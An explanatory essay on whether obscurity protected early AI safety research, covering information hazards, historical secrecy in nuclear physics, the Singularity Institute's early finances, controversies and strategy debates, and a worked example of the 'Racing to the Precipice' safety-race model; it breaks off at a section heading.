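# Whether obscurity protected early AI safety work, and what attention cost

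## What obscurity could protect a research field from

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Until about 2014 a few small institutes did most of this work, and most governments, companies and activists ignored them. Attention grew from 2014, and much more strongly from 2023, along with money, laws, rival laboratories, organised opposition, spying and violence. AI itself also became far more powerful and valuable over the same years, so the timing alone doesn't show that neglect had protected the field.

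Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded the oldest of the institutes, the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launched at Cambridge in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that later organised open letters on AI, followed in 2014. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the early field had close connections with transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. From 2013 the field grew closer to effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, which became a main source of funding.

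### The rise in attention

The first wave of attention began in 2014, when Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking spoke publicly about the danger from AI. The second followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and it drew much more press coverage. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest climb after 2022. That count covers AI risks in general, so it doesn't show how much of the coverage concerned extinction.

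Polls come closer. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counted how many name AI unprompted. Pew Research Center (2026) asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited.

| Year | Name AI unprompted as an extinction risk (Existential Risk Observatory) | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) |
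| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | no survey | 37% |
| 2022 | 7% (December) | 38% |
| 2023 | 12% (April) | 52% |
| 2024 | 15% (April) | 51% |
| 2025 | 24% (December) | 50% |
| 2026 | 34% | 52% |

General unease barely changed after a jump between 2022 and 2023, but people increasingly associated AI with extinction. The Observatory uses samples of only 300 people, and according to its 2026 update the 34% means little by itself, so the direction is more reliable than the level. In September 2026 the subject reached a new audience when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views on X, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic is a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. Politicians in the United States and Britain responded within about 48 hours, and Fortune (2026) judged that none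 of four earlier episodes had produced such a quick and bipartisan reaction.

### Obscurity, secrecy, salience

Obscurity means being little known or not taken seriously. Secrecy is a deliberate choice to withhold something, and either can exist without the other. The Singularity Institute was obscure in 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* for anyone to read. In 2018, when many more people had heard of the institute, it announced that it would keep its research private by default.

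Salience is how much the public, press and politicians notice and care about an issue. Scholars of public opinion often use the word more narrowly to mean an issue's rank among the problems people consider important, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) does. By that measure, AI was still a minor issue in mid-2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

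Hostile attention leads to coercion, theft, intimidation, violence or a campaign to discredit. Ordinary criticism and open lobbying are opposition, which researchers should expect in any field with public ambitions. Election spending by a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates) is normally opposition too, whatever the amount. It becomes hostile when it pays for intimidation or a campaign to discredit.

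### How attention can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the standard account of why attention might be dangerous. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, from which a capable developer can work out the details. In an attention hazard, drawing attention to an idea or data raises the risk, even if it is already public.

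The argument for obscurity assumes that adversaries don't know which attack would do the most damage. They have countless options, and Bostrom calls finding the most effective one a "vast search task". Defenders who discuss their worst vulnerabilities in public do part of that search for them, and the better the defenders are at identifying real weaknesses, the more they help. The fact that information is already in the literature is therefore a poor defence of publicising it, because it can sit in a journal for decades without anyone hostile seeing its importance.

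Anyone who argues that advanced AI could overpower humanity is also arguing that it would be immensely powerful, and a government or an investor may hear only the second part. One feared result is a race in which developers or states hurry and cut precautions because they think a rival might build it first. Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which people are targeted or disliked because of what they know.

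He was cataloguing possible harms, and he expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are compared with the benefits of information. His paper gives a reason to look for cases but does not supply them.

In a message about biological weapons dated 15 April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told the head of al-Qaeda's military committee that the group had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent public worries about how easy they were to make. The message was on one of two computers that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who quote it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggest a television appearance by the US defense secretary, William Cohen, as a possible source. In November 1997, Cohen held up a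 five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city.

This is almost exactly the mechanism Bostrom described, in the adversary's own words, but it has limits as evidence. Bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, so the warnings seem to have steered an existing ambition more than created one. George Tenet, a former CIA director, gave a different origin, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The warnings also drew Zawahiri's attention to these weapons, but making them proved harder, and the programme failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion came.

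Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to withhold results that might lead to a nuclear bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that the plan collapsed in April, when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris decided to publish its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. American physicists had no system for withholding fission research until the summer of 1940, when Gregory Breit, acting on his own initiative, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones.

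The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud report, in which a British committee found that a bomb was feasible, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Flyorov's inference is therefore good evidence that silence can inform a rival, but weak evidence that it changed what the rival did. Publicity had also informed the Soviets earlier. Soviet researchers first learned how far the American and German programmes had advanced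 from a New York Times article in 1940, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which is also on Holloway's book.

Yet the censorship did protect the American physicists' data, if not the idea. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. Under pressure, Fermi agreed not to publish the measurement. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but could never get enough of it.

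Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the absence of new papers because earlier ones had been published. Nobody draws conclusions when a group they have never heard of stops publishing. A famous field cannot become obscure again by ceasing to publish, and Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea make it look more valuable.

### What obscurity costs

Szilard's case also supports the opposite view, that obscurity does harm. AI safety researchers have treated him as a forerunner. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists his secret patent of the 1930s and his later campaign against publication among past efforts that resemble theirs. When he proposed in 1935 that physicists keep dangerous results among themselves, leading British scientists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted money from the patent. They were right about the mechanisms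 he then had in mind. But four years later, when he was right, his lack of standing helped to defeat his plan for secrecy. Weart notes that Joliot's team saw the plan as the project of two refugees on the edge of Columbia University's physics department, and might have found it more plausible if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them.

A neglected field also has trouble raising money and attracting good critics. Bostrom describes how this can sustain itself. Some topics appeal to crackpots, so able researchers and their sponsors avoid them to protect their reputations. The work then falls to people with less training or less to lose, which gives outsiders another reason to stay away. Errors survive longer in such a field because few competent people think its arguments are worth refuting. Physicists of the 1930s objected to secrecy for a similar reason. They believed that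 interfering with open criticism would corrupt science as well as slow it, and obscurity can do the same even when nobody hides their work.

The political harm from attention is less obvious. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers of companies, which have high stakes but which the public rarely follows. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the issue, and organised managers got the rules they wanted through superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, which mattered more than campaign donations. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. He summarises the finding in his chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Ten years later, in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, he found that low-salience lobbying was still thriving, even as noisier populist politics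 challenged business elsewhere.

Extending the argument about takeover law to AI is an inference, but a fairly direct one. If voters ignore the rules for AI, the companies that build it will have the largest say in writing them. Safety advocates who prefer a low profile may make fewer enemies, but they leave the rules to the companies, which are the best organised group involved.

### Three questions, and why they are hard to answer

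Before blaming a particular harm on attention, one has to ask whether the field had anything worth attacking while it was obscure. The early institutes had no valuable model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies these numbers has the model. A thief at the Singularity Institute in 2005 would have found little worth selling, so if nobody broke in, the lack of valuables may explain that better than the institute's low profile does.

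An actor may be responding to warnings about AI or to AI's value. Zawahiri's message is unusual because he cited the warnings himself. A spy could copy model weights because they are valuable, without having read anything about extinction. Stalin's government had spies' reports on the bomb for years, but Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that they were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. Soviet physicists got everything they asked for only after Hiroshima had made the weapon's value obvious.

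It also matters whether the attention would have come anyway. According to the best estimates for the Soviet bomb, given in Carnegie Quarterly, stolen secrets helped to produce a test in 1949, but Soviet scientists could have managed one by 1951 or 1952 without them. By those figures, the leak ended the West's monopoly two or three years early, which was a serious loss but a much smaller one than "the spies gave Stalin the bomb" would suggest.

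Timing complicates all such estimates for AI, because the models improved while public concern grew. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* shows the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests of AI models, rising from 5 in early 2023 to 53.4 in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who named AI as an extinction risk rose from 7% to 34%. Famous warnings could have caused that increase, but so could the improvement in the models. The Existential Risk Observatory's update tentatively attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily covered "rogue AI" events.

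Studies of the press around the launch of ChatGPT suggest that the product drove coverage more than warnings did. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles with danger-related language rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the release. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles on short-term risks increased most, while those on long-term risks, including extinction, grew only modestly. If warnings of extinction had driven the coverage, one would expect articles on long-term risks to have grown more. But the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, less than four months after the launch, so coverage "after ChatGPT" may reflect both the product and the letter.

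Subtracting the effect of capability and crediting the remainder to the warnings would not work either. Warnings may have drawn founders and investors into AI, in which case attention caused some of the growth in capability, and the subtraction would hide that. National trends cannot separate the two effects, but individual cases sometimes can, if records show what reason an attacker, donor or legislator gave and whether they acted after a warning or after a product release.

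## The Singularity Institute before 2013: little money and few enemies

Until 2013 the Singularity Institute employed only a few people, depended on a few large donors and published most of its thinking. Those years are the baseline for judging what attention later changed. There was some mockery, a quarrel on an internet forum and a theft, but very little that looks like an attack on the institute for its views.

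### From building AI to making it safe

The institute began with a plan to build superhuman AI. From 2000 to 2006 it stated its purpose on US tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky had posted *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000, months before the founding. In 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language to help build such an AI, but cancelled it in 2003. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the central problem became making AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals fit reasonably well with what humans want.

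The later mission statements reflect the change. The 2007 version referred to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and the 2010 version put the theory of safe AI first and added the aim of creating a research community. But the institute had not given up on building such an AI. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were laying the groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI, and that the project could eventually cost several million dollars a year, according to the notes in Karnofsky (2011). A small non-profit was telling the US tax authorities and anyone else who asked that it hoped to create an intelligence far beyond any human's. If officials had thought it could succeed, they would have had good reason to be alarmed.

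### Staff, money and output

The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an unaffiliated reader's review of its tax filings for 2002 to 2009. Income rose from 2006, when large donors arrived. In 2007 three of them, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000. Most of the revenue came from Thiel and several other large donors, not from the broad base of small donations the reviewer had expected. The institute's reserves would not have covered a year's spending.

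By early 2011 the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The staff told Karnofsky that four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, with Yudkowsky earning the most. Some other researchers worked for room, board and $1,500 a month. Under its later name, MIRI, the organisation spent $6.51 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

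The institute produced far more essays than research papers. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex blog post *Tumblr on MIRI* summarises a 2014 debate in which a critic with a physics doctorate counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's whole existence. Alexander answered that the institute had mostly done outreach until 2013, so papers were the wrong measure. Its best-known writing was Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts about rationality, which he finished in 2009 on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded that year.

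Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was also small, but it had the university's name and regularly published peer-reviewed papers. Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008, which included chapters by Yudkowsky. AI was only one of the Oxford group's subjects. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director in November 2011, wrote in 2012 that the Oxford group had been focusing on AI risk for nine months. The whole field therefore consisted of perhaps one or two dozen people, many of whom spent much of their time on other work.

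### Ignored, but not hidden

The institute put its arguments online, and anyone could join LessWrong and dispute them. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), Salamon, one of its researchers, publicly invited strangers to work on its projects, after 15 forum members had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to its tax filings back to 2000. The staff made one exception to this openness, telling Karnofsky that publishing know-how of general use for building AI could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission".

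The institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had popularised the idea of a "singularity", a point at which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The first Summit was a one-day event at Stanford, and later ones took place in the San Francisco area and New York. Admission was free until 2008. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, the Guardian, TIME, Popular Science and Popular Mechanics all ran articles connected with the conference, and recordings of the talks reached hundreds of thousands of people online. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who became a donor, valued the Summit as a place to spread the ideas (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). The founders of the AI company DeepMind met Thiel through it. The institute sold the conference to Singularity University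 in December 2012.

Much of this publicity was about the singularity rather than the danger of AI. Karnofsky watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits and thought neither shared the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that transparency and strong institutions would keep AI safe.

A few specialists paid attention to the warnings. In December 2009 the third edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time. Most people who came across the subject did not take it seriously. GiveWell (2010) thought it a shame that many "laugh off" discussion of AI's risks. In a post quoted in the comments on *SIAI—An Examination*, a supporter complained that the institute had collected $9,606 on the fundraising site Causes.com and ranked about 350th, behind Romania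 Animal Rescue.

### The unwelcome attention on record

Yudkowsky had expected a harsher reaction than the mockery and argument he mostly got. He once wrote that an idea one "shock level" beyond what people are used to excites them, but that one four levels beyond "can get you burned at the stake". Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* is fairly affectionate, though it puts his beliefs about machines alongside the belief of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, that Jesus rose from the dead. Its author recalls that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

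The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research, was a more serious opponent. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that he had not seen a clear logical argument anywhere for the "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AI would very probably end humanity unless someone had specially designed it to be safe. This was ordinary opposition, and it was useful to an organisation that had few informed critics.

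The institute brought its strangest publicity on itself. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, because reading the argument supposedly put the reader at risk. Other users promptly rejected it, according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years under a general policy against spreading potential information hazards, as Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* recounts. People who took up the story on other sites tended to be more interested in the deletion than in Roko's claims. One LessWrong user reported shrugging off the original post and becoming distressed only after learning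 that it had been censored and that others took it so seriously. This fits Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression.

### The Glenn Beck episode

The deletions also provoked the one deliberate attempt to make trouble for the field. Late in 2010, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a user called "waitingforgodel" threatened to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% every time Yudkowsky censored a post. The user would do this by sending emails, and perhaps making phone calls, to promote a law that conservatives would find easy to endorse and that would make the first advanced AI less likely to be friendly. The user claimed to have acted on the threat 20 minutes after a deletion. Other members were appalled, and one calculated that, by the user's own figures, the reprisal amounted to about 6,790 expected deaths.

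In June 2012 the conservative American broadcaster Glenn Beck published *Cowards*, a book whose last chapter was about the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Forum members immediately remembered the threat. In at least one later retelling, the user had persuaded Beck that AI was dangerous to discredit the subject by association.

The chapter does not fit that story well. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* reproduces the text, which is mostly enthusiastic and draws heavily on Kurzweil. It says that machines with different aims from ours "should make us nervous", names the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute as the groups working on the problem, and says regretfully that people spend more on lipstick research than on this work. Its villains are politicians and entrenched businesses who want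 to slow progress, so it is hard to see the chapter as the work of someone lobbying for a damaging law. *Book Review*, in the conservative magazine The New American, also took the chapter to mean that technology "will ultimately save us". Beck was himself interested in Kurzweil and had him on his television programme that November, according to *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2012). Nothing on record connects the emails to the book.

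One member of the forum called the chapter the best mainstream account of the institute so far, while others feared that Beck's reputation would put off donors, academics and officials. Another predicted that Beck's critics would ignore the chapter because they had juicier material. That seems to have been right, since there is no sign of a political campaign against the institute afterwards.

### The theft

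By contrast, the theft did serious damage. In November 2009 the institute discovered that $118,803 was missing, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Amy Willey Labenz, who had started as an intern in September, noticed discrepancies that everyone else had overlooked, and by the end of the year the institute had made her its chief compliance officer.

In its tax filing, the institute blamed a contractor for the theft. According to a comment on *SIAI Fundraising*, the contractor's job required access to the accounts, and the institute did not adequately control that access. Muehlhauser later wrote that two former employees had stolen the money, and that in 2012 the institute had won judgments ordering both to repay it. It had recovered only several thousand dollars by then, though at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

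Nothing suggests that the thieves cared about AI. They took money because they had access to it, and obscurity did not protect the organisation from people who already worked there. Obscurity may even have made the theft easier, because a young organisation that relies on trust and a few friendly donors has less reason to install proper controls than one under constant outside scrutiny.

### What it cost to be ignored

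In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He posted the critique only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

Karnofsky thought that reducing the risk of extinction was a promising cause, but that the institute's approach would make matters worse if it had any effect at all. Even if the institute built a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the probability of catastrophe above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail without experiments and feedback, and that by the institute's own account even a small error would probably be fatal.

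Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, in which AI works as a tool rather than an agent. Both kinds of program work out which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays the result for a person to consider, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, yet Karnofsky found almost nothing from the institute on why advanced AI could not. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

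He was just as critical of the organisation, saying it had few impressive endorsements, published little for its size, and avoided tests that might have shown whether its staff were as rational as they believed. He advised donors who cared about extinction risks to set money aside for other groups instead.

Muehlhauser, who read a draft, agreed that much of the criticism was either correct, especially about past competence, or something the institute had not answered in clear writing. In his full reply he defended the central case. He argued that tools would have hidden dangers of their own and that there would be strong incentives to turn them into agents, so the world would need experts in AI safety either way. He admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because, until very recently, there had been too little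 interest and money to start forming a proper research team.

The exchange shows that neglect held back the institute's work. Twelve years after its founding, the institute had still not properly answered in print a question that an intelligent outsider thought basic. Computer scientists who took the institute seriously would probably have forced an answer much sooner. Karnofsky had already told the staff in 2011 that he had seen few decisive rebuttals of their arguments, but that this might be because the best-placed experts were "more or less ignoring you".

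Obscurity did not cause all of the institute's problems. The institute was short of recognised researchers and published results, and it could have done more about both while it was still obscure. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a forum discussion from late 2011, someone asserted that essentially no academics believed the institute did high-quality research. The reply was that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its work on decision theory a major advance and was frustrated that it had not done more to tell academics about it. Money was not always the obstacle either, since the staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding.

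Nor did criticism drive its supporters away. Karnofsky's post became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

### Why so little happened

The institute may have attracted few attacks because it was little known. Most people who might have harmed it had never heard of it, and many of the rest thought it ridiculous. Alexander wrote in 2014 that the idea of an intelligence explosion had started the previous decade at the level of "Time Cube", a notorious crank website. Governments do not usually spy on people they take for cranks, and companies have no reason to spend money fighting them.

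But the institute was visible enough that this explanation looks incomplete. National magazines wrote about its conference, and Beck described its work to a mass audience. If obscurity had been its main protection, we would expect this attention to have brought at least some trouble. A simpler explanation is that there was nothing to attack. The institute had no valuable model weights, no product for a regulator to restrict, and no bill before a legislature that threatened anyone's profits, and it was nowhere near building the machine it described.

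The evidence for this is only suggestive. The press and Beck were mostly interested in Kurzweil's hopeful version of the future, so their coverage was a poor test of how people would react to widespread warnings of extinction. The record may also be incomplete, because the Institute took some time to notice the loss of a fifth of its budget and would probably have missed a careful spy.

On balance, the institute had few enemies more because it had little worth taking than because it was little known. The one thing it had of obvious value to an outsider was the money in its bank account, and people who knew how to get at it stole a large part of it.

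## The 2012–2013 debate over whether to seek attention

People in the field discussed what attention might do before the first wave of it began in 2014. They worried most that publicity might start a race, but hardly anyone concluded that the field should stay obscure. They disagreed mainly about whom to tell and whether anyone would listen.

### A political movement or a few researchers

In April 2012 Muehlhauser, then running the Singularity Institute, began exchanging letters for publication with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, started from the shared view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, would probably arrive this century and could threaten humanity's existence.

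Hibbard worried more that an AI would learn the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominate everyone else on their behalf than that it would fail to learn human values. He therefore wanted the public to understand AI and control it democratically. On 11 April he asked how to create "a political movement in favor of AI benefitting all humans". Five days later he named movements to model it on, including the environmental, civil rights and arms control movements, and suggested starting with things people already cared about, such as privacy and lost jobs.

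He also argued that the institute would need politics even if its priorities were right. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down other AI research. Hibbard wrote that nobody could do this worldwide without an intense political effort, and that once someone knew how to build safe AI, making developers comply would also take politics. He thought slowing AI was impossible anyway, because businesses, investors, armies and medical researchers all had strong reasons to want more of it. If he was right, keeping quiet would have gained little time.

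Muehlhauser replied on 13 April that slowing AI was very hard but possible, and offered two ideas. The first was to persuade the few people doing the most promising work on AGI, which might delay key insights by years or decades. He cited Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, as an example of a scientist who had changed his mind. The second was to get governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but he warned that if they took it that seriously, "our actions might instead trigger an arms race" and bring superintelligence sooner.

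He was also sceptical about educating the public. He suspected from history that the masses could not make wise decisions about something so complex, though he added that experts might do no better. But in the same letter he listed raising awareness, raising money and recruiting researchers as the things to do, and he hoped the Singularity Summit was educating people, so he was hardly arguing for obscurity. He seems to have wanted the attention of scientists and donors much more than that of voters and governments, but he did not explain how the institute could attract the first group without the second.

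The worry about an arms race takes up a single sentence, and neither man returned to it. From 16 April Muehlhauser steered the exchange towards whether a machine could be relied on to adopt human values, and they argued about that until the summer. Muehlhauser, the institute's head, had clearly foreseen the risk, but nothing in these letters shows that he had studied it.

### Doubts that outreach would work

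Early in 2013 Muehlhauser argued for holding back on more practical grounds, because he expected outreach to fail rather than to work too well. Answering a reader's questions, he said that the institute had to decide case by case whether to keep research secret, and that he was about to meet Yudkowsky and others to discuss whether to publish one particular result. He favoured sharing safety ideas with other AI projects, but thought a big outreach effort was probably premature. He said the institute needed clearer arguments and more visible progress before it could expect to convince even a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers, and that the people then working on AGI were probably not the ones who would eventually build it.

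That October, Karnofsky, who had published his critique of the institute the year before, called a meeting about its strategy. The other participants were Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

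Muehlhauser remarked that very few people treated AI safety as anything like a full-time job, so there was almost nobody to engage with. Steinhardt said he knew of no one working on how to give an AI the right way of arriving at its goals. Yudkowsky replied that he expected this to still be true in 30 years.

Most of the conversation was technical, and when outreach came up it meant outreach to academics. Karnofsky believed the problem was far too big for MIRI and had to become a field like string theory, so MIRI should convince machine-learning researchers that the danger was real. Yudkowsky said he would like that plan better if he could picture everyone knowing how to build a Friendly AI without someone having built an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that 90% of the work on Friendly AI would be building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing the research would largely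 mean publishing how to build AI. Muehlhauser thought one of their more substantive disagreements was whether to tackle the problem in public or under tighter security. But the fear was of leaking technical knowledge, which can reach a few rivals even if the field stays obscure.

Governments came up mostly near the end. Karnofsky guessed that serious cooperation tends to follow once people recognise a technology as dangerous, and he suggested checking this against history. Yudkowsky cited Szilard, whose efforts led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Roosevelt paid attention, "which I think totally wouldn't happen nowadays", Yudkowsky said. He thought governments could understand that biotechnology was dangerous, but not that nanotechnology or AI was. Amodei and Karnofsky had more faith in officials. Amodei believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,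 had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Karnofsky thought that anyone who could point to a national security danger would find powerful backers fairly easily.

One of Yudkowsky's remarks does resemble the fear of 2012. He said that recognised AI leaders might get a $100 million project by telling politicians that the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, but he was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. Still, the participants worried far more about being ignored, and nobody at the meeting mentioned an arms race or proposed keeping governments uninformed.

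### The racing model

That same month, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the fear of a race a precise form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute. They imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that hits every team.

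A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and also runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards losing to a safe rival as no better than a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety gains them little. When *µ* is close to 0, skimping determines who wins the race, and every team ends up taking no precautions.

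Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They considered three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

### An example with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1.5.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.75 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change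 its safety level. For *n* teams, the general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half of *x*. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety of 0.6 and scores 0.6. A rival with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, scores 0.2 and loses. The more capable team always wins, and the higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1.5 averages 1. The winner's safety therefore averages 0.5, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50%.

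If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the other team divided by the enmity, *e*, again up to 1. With an enmity of 1, its safety equals its lead. If it took any more precautions, the other team could win by abandoning its own, and would have nothing to lose by trying. A lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more leaves none. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is about 52%.

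The same formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity or the number of teams changes and *µ* stays at 1.5:

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

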